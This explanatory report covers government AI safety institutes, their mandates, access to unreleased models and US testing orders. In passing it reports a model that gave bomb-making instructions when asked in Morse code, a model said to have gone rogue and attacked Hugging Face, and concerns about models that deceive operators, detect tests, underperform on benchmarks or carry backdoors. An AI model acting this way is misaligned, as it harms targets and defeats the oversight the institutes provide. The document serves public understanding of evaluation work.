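# AI safety institutes and the EU AI Act: how governments evaluate advanced AI models

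## What AI safety institutes are and why governments set them up

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without legal power over the companies that build them. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, and about a dozen governments now have one. Official names differ (some are "security" institutes, others evaluation centres), but their core work is similar. Technical staff get access to a model, sometimes before its release, and try to find out whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it might act in ways its operators could not control. Outside the European Union, they mostly need the developers' permission to do this.

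### What the institutes test

The institutes concentrate on frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given time. The term has no agreed definition. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for its institute, acknowledged disagreement over the term and used it loosely for the cutting edge of the technology. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) offers a more practical definition, under which a general-purpose model is at the frontier if it trails the state of the art by no more than a year on a broad set of capability tests. On that definition, a model can drop off the frontier without changing, because newer ones overtake it.

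AI safety institutes focus on the newest models because people understand them least. Nobody programs these models function by function, so even their developers learn what they can do largely by trying them out. Variengien and Martinet (2024) add in *AI Safety Institutes* that users can extend a model with tools after its release, which makes the upper limit of its abilities even harder to determine.

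An evaluation is a structured form of this trying-out, and it comes in three kinds.

A capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something. For example, testers ask a model a fixed set of virology questions and compare its score with that of human experts. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's assessment of its own coding model, reports that experts scored 22% on one such set, while gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored about 41%. Such a score measures knowledge and does not prove that the model would help anyone grow a pathogen.

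A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do without anyone telling it to. For example, any current chatbot can say that it is a machine, but a propensity evaluation tests whether it does so when a user asks or passes itself off as a person. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published such a test in June 2026, covering five languages in text and speech. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a shared research agenda, explains that testers need to evaluate both capabilities and propensities because capabilities bear on what harm is possible and propensities on how likely the model is to cause it. Methods for measuring propensities are less mature. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), most existing measures only average how often a tendency shows up, which gives little basis for predicting behaviour in new situations.

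A safeguard evaluation tests whether someone can get past a model's protections, such as its training to refuse harmful requests or the filters on its output. One system described in *The Singapore Consensus* consistently gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code, and nobody discovered this until after its release.

Tests of a model's capabilities and tests of its safeguards overlap in practice. A tester who mistakes a refusal for inability will underrate the model, so measuring a capability can require breaking the safeguards first, as UK AISI explains in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

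### From a British taskforce to many institutes

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the idea of an AI safety institute to the UK. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding ("foundation model" is another name for a large general-purpose model). It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. On 2 November, at the end of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

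*Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reports that the taskforce's safety research and testing moved to the new body. The science department kept the search for public-sector uses of AI and the job of strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities, so the people testing the models were not also in charge of promoting them.

The US announced its own institute the same month. It followed a presidential executive order on AI, as the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* recounts, and sat inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the measurement and standards agency of the Commerce Department. Japan set up a third in February 2024, within an information-technology agency under its economy ministry. (The British and American bodies have both since changed their names and remits.)

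At a follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes in an international network, although several of them, including Germany, Italy and Australia, had no institute yet. Singapore gave the role of safety institute to an existing research centre that same week. Canada had already budgeted for an institute, and France was building an evaluation centre. By October 2024, Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something close to one, and Iyer (2024) noted in *From Safety to Innovation* that India had opened consultations on an institute of its own. Kenya and Australia have since joined the list.

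### What the first institutes had in common

In a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Araujo, Fort and Guest grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three were technical government bodies without regulatory powers, and their mandates were limited to the safety of advanced AI.

Araujo and colleagues think these traits supported one another. Technical work on hard problems attracted well-known researchers, including Paul Christiano in the US and Geoffrey Irving in the UK. Government status probably helped the institutes negotiate access to models, since a company that refused might expect tougher rules later. Having no regulatory power kept the institutes small, quick and out of political fights. This is plausible, but it is inferred from three organisations that were each less than a year old when the study came out.

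The study sorts their work into research, standards and cooperation. Research means developing and running evaluations, plus wider work on how to make models safe. Standards are guidelines and test procedures that the institutes could recommend to others but not impose. Cooperation covers links with companies, academics and other governments. Evaluation is part of all three, because the same test can produce a research finding, become a template for a standard, or give two governments a concrete project to work on together.

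The UK, US and Japanese institutes differed in practice. By October 2024, only the UK had published substantial results from testing models. The US had detailed plans. Japan had said its institute would do no research and development of its own, and expected to use tests developed elsewhere.

### The case for a state tester

A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to release it, and Brundage and colleagues describe how this can pressure safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. A publicly funded tester has no stake in the launch. There was also no common standard for testing. In 2023 the UK government pointed out that the companies that made the leading systems did most evaluations of them internally, and that outsiders could not verify the results.

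There is some evidence that outside testing helps. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by UK AISI and its American counterpart found safety problems, which the developers fixed before launch. This supports outside testing in general more strongly than government testing in particular, and Brundage and colleagues use it to argue for private auditors.

Access to secret information is the better argument for having the state test AI models. To judge whether a chatbot's answers would bring someone closer to a working chemical weapon, a tester needs to know which steps stop would-be attackers. UK AISI says that detailed work of this kind often needs highly sensitive information about threat actors and specific paths to harm. The British founding paper concluded that only governments can run evaluations on national security. "Only" seems slightly too strong, since a government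 could give a contractor security clearance, though it would still decide who sees what. The argument doesn't apply to other subjects on the British institute's original list, such as biased outputs or the effect of AI on users' mental health, which a university could test for.

AI safety institutes also help ministers keep up with the technology. The British government gave its institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, reasoning that it could not write sensible rules for a technology it did not understand. Staff who test each new generation of models can tell ministers what has changed since the last one, which would be useful even if every test only confirmed what the developer had already found.

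*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes outside AI, mostly American, in fields such as aviation, finance and medical software. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the information was sensitive, the companies' claims were costly to verify, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, for example, officials help design the audit, gather the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors.

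Stein and colleagues placed the most safety-critical tests of AI models at the aviation end, especially those that require examining a model's inner workings. They would have private firms, under public oversight, audit companies' governance and security and run tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs. They say their study describes where states get involved but does not measure whether that involvement works.

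### The case for leaving it to others

Developers may be better testers than outsiders because they know their own models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that some argue this knowledge lets developers draw out better performance through more skilful prompting. A clumsy outside test can miss a dangerous ability and give false reassurance. Testing can still combine developers' expertise with outsiders' independence. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that developers should produce the baseline analysis of a model's risks, and that outside evaluators should then check, challenge or extend it with information of their own.

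Participants at the same workshop heard a warning that no organisation should provide services to a developer and later audit it. This is a bit awkward for institutes such as UK AISI, which describes independent evaluators as constructive partners to developers, who can use feedback on successful attacks to strengthen their safeguards. An evaluator may find it hard to be neutral about a safeguard it helped to fix.

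Private assessors already exist, including the non-profit groups METR and Apollo Research. Brundage and colleagues want many more of them, partly because they doubt that governments alone will have the expertise, capacity and agility to keep up. However, Stein and colleagues cite earlier research showing that private auditors do poor work when they share conflicts of interest with the firm under audit. To address this problem, Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" working to government-approved standards. But a government that approves those standards needs officials who understand the tests, so a system of private assessors still seems to require something like an institute. Private assessors also share the institutes' main weakness, because they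 need developers' permission to examine the models, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes.

The remaining objection is that bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization could already do much of this work, and that new institutes will duplicate it. Araujo and colleagues answer that traditional multilateral organisations are often slow, that an institute's technical staff could speed up standard-writing, and that some overlap is useful as a second line of defence. A written standard also doesn't test anything by itself. Araujo and colleagues have a weaker answer to concerns about representation. High-income countries set up all the early institutes, while China was pressing for international cooperation to run mainly through the United Nations, where poorer countries also have a voice.

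### Institutes and regulators

A typical AI safety institute can test a model and report what it finds, but unlike a regulator, it cannot make the company act on the findings. The UK government said in 2023 that its institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions.

Some critics think testing means little if the institutes cannot block a release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in *Safety first?* (2024), compared it to testing new drugs against standards set by the drug company, with no official able to refuse approval. It argued that testing is meaningful only if the law gives someone the power to block a release. That goes too far, since developers have fixed problems found by institutes that lacked this power. But those fixes were voluntary, and developers had no obligation to fix problems that were expensive or would delay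 a launch.

The lack of legal power also weakens institutes' claim to independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that an independent evaluator needs freedom of judgement, the practical ability to run and repeat its tests, and continuity over time. An institute that relies on voluntary access doesn't depend on the developer's profits and may have freedom of judgement, but it can lose the other two whenever the developer stops cooperating. Araujo and colleagues discuss a subtler risk, regulatory capture, in which officials who need to stay on good terms with companies may go easy on them. They suggest transparency and leaving enforcement to other agencies as remedies, but concede that putting technical experts and regulatory powers in one body could have benefits.

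The European Commission's AI Office has a safety unit to evaluate general-purpose AI models (the EU AI Act's term for models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks). The office also supervises the companies that provide these models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to back this supervision by compelling access and imposing fines.

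## What each institute is charged to do

Ministers or heads of government set up most AI safety institutes without legislation, so their successors can change an institute's name and tasks at short notice. The British and American governments both did so in 2025, and the American institute got its third name in autumn 2026. The table shows nine national mandates as of late 2026.

| Institute | Origin | Place in government | Main work | Legal status |
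|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Government decision, November 2023 | Science and technology department | Tests models for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, criminal use and loss of human control | No statute, no power over developers |
| US: CAISSI | Commerce Department, after an executive order, November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks; assesses foreign models; helps write voluntary standards | No statute, no power over developers |
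| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Government decision, February 2024 | Information-technology agency under the economy ministry | Coordinates ministries and writes guidance on testing | No regulatory power |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Government designation of an existing centre, May 2024 | University research centre with public funding | Researches test methods and safer model design | No regulatory power |
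| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Government decision, November 2024 | State electronics research institute | Assesses risks and develops tests and standards | Basis in statute since January 2026; the science ministry enforces |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Government decision, November 2024 | Innovation department | Funds and directs research | No regulatory power |
| France: INESIA | Government decision, January 2025 | Prime minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | Coordinates existing testing and security bodies | No legal personality of its own |
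| India: AI Safety Institute | Government decision, January 2025 | Information-technology ministry | Coordinates research at universities and other partners | No regulatory power |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Government decision, November 2025 | Industry department | Tests models and advises regulators | No regulatory power |

Unlike the AI Office, none of the nine institutes can compel access to a model. They differ mostly in how much testing they do themselves and which harms they look for.

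### The United Kingdom

UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Parliament never passed an act to create it, so a minister can redirect it in a speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, did this in February 2025 when he changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in his *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*.

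Kyle justified the new name by saying it matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He said its staff are scientists, not politicians, and that they don't look into freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias or discrimination. The risks he assigned to them were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks (where they build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre), and the possibility that AI could undermine human control.

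He also gave the institute new work. It would work with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory to assess models' dual-use scientific abilities, which can serve both legitimate research and weapons development. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, including on ways to stop abusers from using AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the developer had released them openly. Kyle said that Britain would share the test results with allies but couldn't discuss them in public.

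Kyle kept loss of control in the institute's remit, although it fits a bit awkwardly under "security" if the word means protection against an enemy. He argued that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that losing oversight of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

The renaming added no powers, and Kyle said testing was "not a barrier to market access". The Labour government took office in July 2024 promising binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said a frontier AI bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. The bill would also have turned the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. The government had still not introduced the bill by September 2026. Until such a law passes, a future minister could close the institute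 or narrow its remit without a vote in Parliament.

### The American directives

In June 2025, four months after Britain dropped "Safety" from its institute's name, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had long been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The complaint was odd because the institute had never had the power to censor or regulate anyone.

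Lutnick made the centre the federal government's main point of contact with industry for testing and joint research on commercial AI. The centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The centre also helps write security guidelines and voluntary standards.

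The centre is also directed to compare American systems with those of adversaries and to track who is adopting foreign models. It is to check adversaries' systems for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) and malign foreign influence. For example, it has assessed models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai.

Lutnick also told the centre to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to help ensure US dominance of international AI standards. These tasks are in tension with testing. If the centre finds a serious flaw in an American model, it might be tempted to understate it, because it also has to persuade other governments not to regulate such models too heavily. Britain, by contrast, did not make promoting AI part of its institute's job when it set the institute up.

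The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then gave the centre seventeen more assignments. The examples in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* go well beyond weapons and include studies of how much AI raises workers' productivity, checks on whether one language model can reliably grade another, and measurements of "foreign political bias" in models.

Lutnick's examples of demonstrable risks do not include loss of human control, but evaluators can still examine it under cybersecurity. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House hearing that week that the attack showed how urgent the centre's mission was. But an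 evaluator who treats control as part of cybersecurity could miss a model that deceives its operators without breaking into anything.

Other agencies hold much of the specialist knowledge the centre needs. To draw on it, the original institute set up a taskforce in November 2024 called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. They develop evaluation methods together, assess national security risks and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

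TRAINS covers more subjects than Lutnick's examples do, including nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. It remained in place after the change of administration, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. This is some evidence that the testing work continued across the two presidencies even though official language changed a lot.

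### Bills to put the American centre into law

FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised the centre. Obernolte has led the House effort to change this. In January 2026 he argued that the institute and its successor had many of the same functions and that it was unhealthy for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

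Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed at the same hearing that Congress should put the centre into law, but he wanted it to focus on standards, which he considered NIST's real strength. By July he was telling lawmakers that the centre needed resources to recruit people for "the important work of testing and evaluation". Unlike standards work, which can rely mostly on published research and consultation, testing requires access to the models and people who know how to attack them.

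Four senators from both parties introduced a bill in February 2026 that would give the centre a legal basis, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports. An earlier version passed a Senate committee in 2024 but went no further. In the House, the science committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill on 25 June 2026. The bill would rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

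The House had not voted on the bill by mid-September. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Obernolte told an industry conference that Congress might combine the bill with related measures for a December vote. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before then lapses, and its sponsors have to start again. Support from both parties makes a revival fairly likely, although cooperation on AI legislation is under strain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that Obernolte's Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, might advance a related bill on frontier developers without him.

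A statute would protect the centre from abolition by an unfriendly administration, but probably wouldn't make the centre a regulator. Under the June 2026 draft, the centre would write voluntary guidelines, evaluate AI systems and monitor progress. The related bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of the largest models to submit to review by independent verification organisations rather than by the centre.

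### A new name and a move towards the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute and that the two terms have the same legal meaning for now. The order also asked officials to draft a new federal definition within 60 days, but only Congress could adopt it.

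CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name is misleading, because researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, and the centre tests ordinary commercial models. Its tasks are the same as before. The list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's list of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

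Control of the centre matters more than its name. On 12 October CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had reportedly invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The centre has a role in the voluntary pre-release testing scheme that Trump ordered in June 2026 (Executive Order 14409), so the White House has a practical reason to want the centre's staff close by.

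The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former officials told it that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and neither makes clear whether anyone has formally changed jobs. CAISSI is still officially part of NIST, whose head is filling in as CAISSI's director.

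Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. They don't claim this has happened, but their fear seems reasonable because offices that answer directly to the president have more reason than a measurement agency to avoid embarrassing news about American companies. Others told AP that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. White House backing might also make developers more willing to cooperate, which matters a lot because the centre can't compel them.

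Some technical work has continued. In late October, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of test questions meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that DualChem was the first such test from Scale's partnership with the centre.

The centre's longer-term role may depend on the Super Intelligence Force, a new body that Trump announced on 4 October. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports Clayton's appointment to lead it. The Force is to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027.

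The Force's subjects overlap heavily with CAISSI's. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that they include cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and a review of how AI companies report breaches and hacks. The Force's charter allows the administration to extend its work or transfer it elsewhere, so the Force could end up adding to CAISSI's work or taking over part of it.

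### The other national institutes

Japan's institute mainly coordinates the ministries and agencies that deal with AI. It also publishes guides to evaluation and red-teaming for others to use. Araujo and colleagues describe its approach to standards as light-touch.

Singapore's institute is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, so its staff are mostly researchers. They work on test methods, safer ways to design and deploy models, and ways to check whether content is genuine. The government's media and communications authority remains responsible for policy.

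South Korea's institute, which is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory, assesses risks, develops test methods and works on standards. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a statutory basis, which the British and American institutes lack. The science ministry enforces the act, so the institute is not a regulator.

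Canada's institute mostly sponsors research. CIFAR, a publicly funded research organisation, runs the programme for academics, and the National Research Council carries out projects the government chooses.

France's institute, INESIA, is a coordinating structure with no separate legal status. Its founding members were the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national metrology and testing laboratory, and a government team that analyses digital platforms. They do the technical work. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers them jointly with the economy ministry.

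India's information-technology ministry also runs its institute as a coordinating hub. Universities and other partners carry out projects on subjects such as bias, deepfake detection and algorithm auditing.

Australia announced its institute in November 2025. Its job is to monitor and test new models, share what it learns with regulators, and tell ministers where existing law falls short. Regulators remain responsible for enforcement.

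### Does "security" leave harms out?

The main objection to the British and American renamings is that "security" covers weapons and hackers but leaves out harms such as discrimination, which can happen without an attacker. A model that screens job applications may mark down women even when its developer, the employer and the applicants all behave honestly.

The objection is correct for Britain, at least on paper. The institute's 2023 founding document listed biased outputs among the subjects it might test, but Kyle later said it would not decide what counts as bias. In the US, the AI Action Plan recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's main guide to managing AI risks.

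In practice the change was probably smaller. In 2024, safety evaluations at the first institutes already centred on dangers such as cyber, chemical and biological misuse. Araujo and colleagues recorded complaints that year that the institutes were too specialised. Some critics thought they might neglect fairness and bias, and others worried that they might neglect competitiveness and innovation. In 2025 the American government responded to the concern about competitiveness by making competitiveness an official task, and both governments moved further from addressing fairness.

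Kyle replied that politicians should decide what counts as discrimination. He was partly right, because someone has to choose what a fair result would be before a tester can measure how far a model departs from it, and people disagree about fairness more than they do about the dangers of nerve gas. But a government can make that choice and leave the measuring to scientists. CAISI's plan to measure foreign political bias is based on this division of work. NIST also kept bias as a subject for its AI consortium, a group of outside organisations whose name lost the word "Safety" in 2026. One of the consortium's six task groups covers the bias and limitations of generative tools, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

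A better defence of the narrow remit is that universities can test models for discrimination. The results of those tests also depend heavily on how an employer or bank uses the model, and Britain's equality and data protection regulators can already investigate those uses. Government specialists who know how attackers build weapons are scarce, so it makes sense for them to spend their time on tests that few others can run.

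However, those regulators usually see a system after it is in use, while an institute may see the underlying model before release. If the institute doesn't look for bias at that stage, probably no other public body will. Adding a standard set of bias tests to an evaluation already under way would take little effort compared with a serious study of weapons risks, so the shortage of specialists doesn't fully justify leaving them out.

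An institute's name is also a poor guide to what its staff study. UK AISI released its test of whether chatbots pass themselves off as people 16 months after it became a "Security" institute, and the test concerns honesty towards ordinary users at least as much as national security. Elsewhere, institutes that kept "Safety" in their names have tended to keep working on fairness. India's institute includes bias among its research subjects, and Japan's guide to evaluation has a category for fairness and inclusion. But research projects and guides are not tests of frontier models, and the British and American institutes have the most experience of running such tests.

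## How institutes get access to unreleased models

A developer that lets an institute test an unreleased model also decides how much the testers see, which limits what they can find out.

### Degrees of access

Developers and testers have no agreed scale of access. The British defence think tank RUSI complains in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that nobody has settled what "adequate" access means, and that some security researchers don't know what kind they have. Access ranges from using the model as an ordinary customer would to working inside the company.

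The most limited form of access is the public interface. Testers send prompts, sometimes thousands of them automatically, and read the answers. This works well for testing safeguards, because if a tester can get instructions for making a nerve agent from the public version, so can other people. But it is a poor way to measure ability, because the safeguards block answers the model could otherwise give.

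For ability tests, a developer can supply a version of the model with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers do not have to break them first. CAISI said in May 2026 that developers frequently did this. UK AISI also had the cyber safeguards switched off for tests it published in December, and it warned in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results did not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. An institute therefore needs the unprotected version to find out what an attacker could do after getting past every safeguard, and the protected version to find out how hard that is.

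Access to a model's reasoning helps testers interpret its failures. Many frontier models write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers often hide some or all of this text from customers. If a model fails to break into a test server, the full text may show whether it lacked the skill, ran into a broken tool or decided not to try. It can also show that the model suspected it was in a test. But the text is only a clue, because it can leave out what produced the model's answer.

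The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Testers who have the weights can retrain the model to see how easily its refusals disappear, study the activity inside the network as well as the output, and keep their test questions secret from the developer. Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as DeepSeek's, but developers of closed models have good reason not to share theirs, because they can't recall a stolen copy. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). An institute that held copies would be another target for thieves.

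Testers who work inside the developer's systems can check claims about the company as well as the model. For example, they can find out whether the monitoring the company describes is switched on, whether the version they tested is the one going on sale, and what the company's staff already use the model for. Testers can't learn these things by sending prompts from outside. However, testers working inside depend on the company's equipment and on what its staff choose to show them.

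RUSI expects evaluators to need more access as models become more sophisticated. It proposes controlling the risks of that access with standard information security rules, such as giving people only the access their task requires and only for a limited time. These rules are easier to apply to a test with a defined question than to a search for dangers nobody has thought of yet, because in such a search the testers can't say in advance what they will need to see.

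### The American agreements with developers

The US institute made its first agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and with Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public reporting on the testing and did not cover other frontier developers.

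On 5 May 2026 CAISI, as the institute was then called, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. CAISI did not say how many different models it had evaluated or how many of the evaluations took place before release.

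The agreements cover testing before and after release as well as joint research, and specialists from other agencies can take part. They also allow testing in classified environments, so testers can ask a model about secret steps in building a weapon without sending the questions through a company's ordinary servers.

### Executive Order 14409

Four weeks later, President Trump ordered a separate route to early access, limited to cyber risks. In April, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of software flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft of the order would have made government vetting mandatory, and that a draft Trump rejected in May provided for 90 days of access. The version he signed on 2 June is voluntary and provides for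 up to 30 days.

Section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the process:

1. Officials develop classified benchmarks (standard tests with scores) for advanced cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead this work.
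2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director and other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets and guard against leaks by insiders.
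4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. They might include companies that run power grids or hospitals, which could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

The order also says that nothing in this section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a much shorter preview and still comply. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify, and early access to it would still depend on CAISI's agreements.

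The order does not mention CAISI, and it gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the head of NIST. Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The Congressional Research Service says dangerous models could escape review if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems attractive to hackers.

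The detailed framework was due within 60 days. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but would not describe it (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). White House staff went through it with selected companies the next day. The administration had still not published it by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

The public knows the framework's contents only from press reports. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it provides for high-security storage of the models, detailed logs of who uses them, and review by officials from several offices. Axios could not establish whether foreign governments might count as trusted partners. According to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*, three unnamed people told reporters that the government would review only closed models.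 If that is correct, it is a serious gap, because early checks are more valuable for open models. Nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model after discovering a danger.

### A secret standard and its only judge

The NSA director sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this means no outside expert can catch a mistake. If the benchmark misses an important hacking skill, for example, the NSA will apply the flawed test to every model, and developers who disagree can't show the public why.

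The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while officials with security clearance keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. But they are less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, has contracts with them. They could still catch technical errors, but they might be slow to criticise a major client. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

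Institutes have good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do badly on them, or the questions could end up in training data and make a model look more capable than it is. Realistic cyber tests may also include attack methods that still work.

These reasons don't justify keeping the whole framework secret. Nobody could cheat on a test by knowing how long a review lasts, who can become a trusted partner or how a developer can challenge a decision. RUSI accepts that some of the process must stay classified, but asks whether a cyber review needs 30 days or whether that was just the period the parties could agree on, which outsiders can't tell without seeing the framework.

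### How voluntary the American system is

Ten days after signing the executive order, the administration showed that it could also force a company to restrict a model. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control law, not the order, to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a licence. Fable 5 was already on sale. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

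Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) first reported the request, citing an unnamed source, and OpenAI confirmed it a day later. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied but said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default.

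The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is an advocacy group and a firm critic of Trump, but free-market critics have similar worries. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the administration could use the government's role in choosing partners against companies it is in dispute with.

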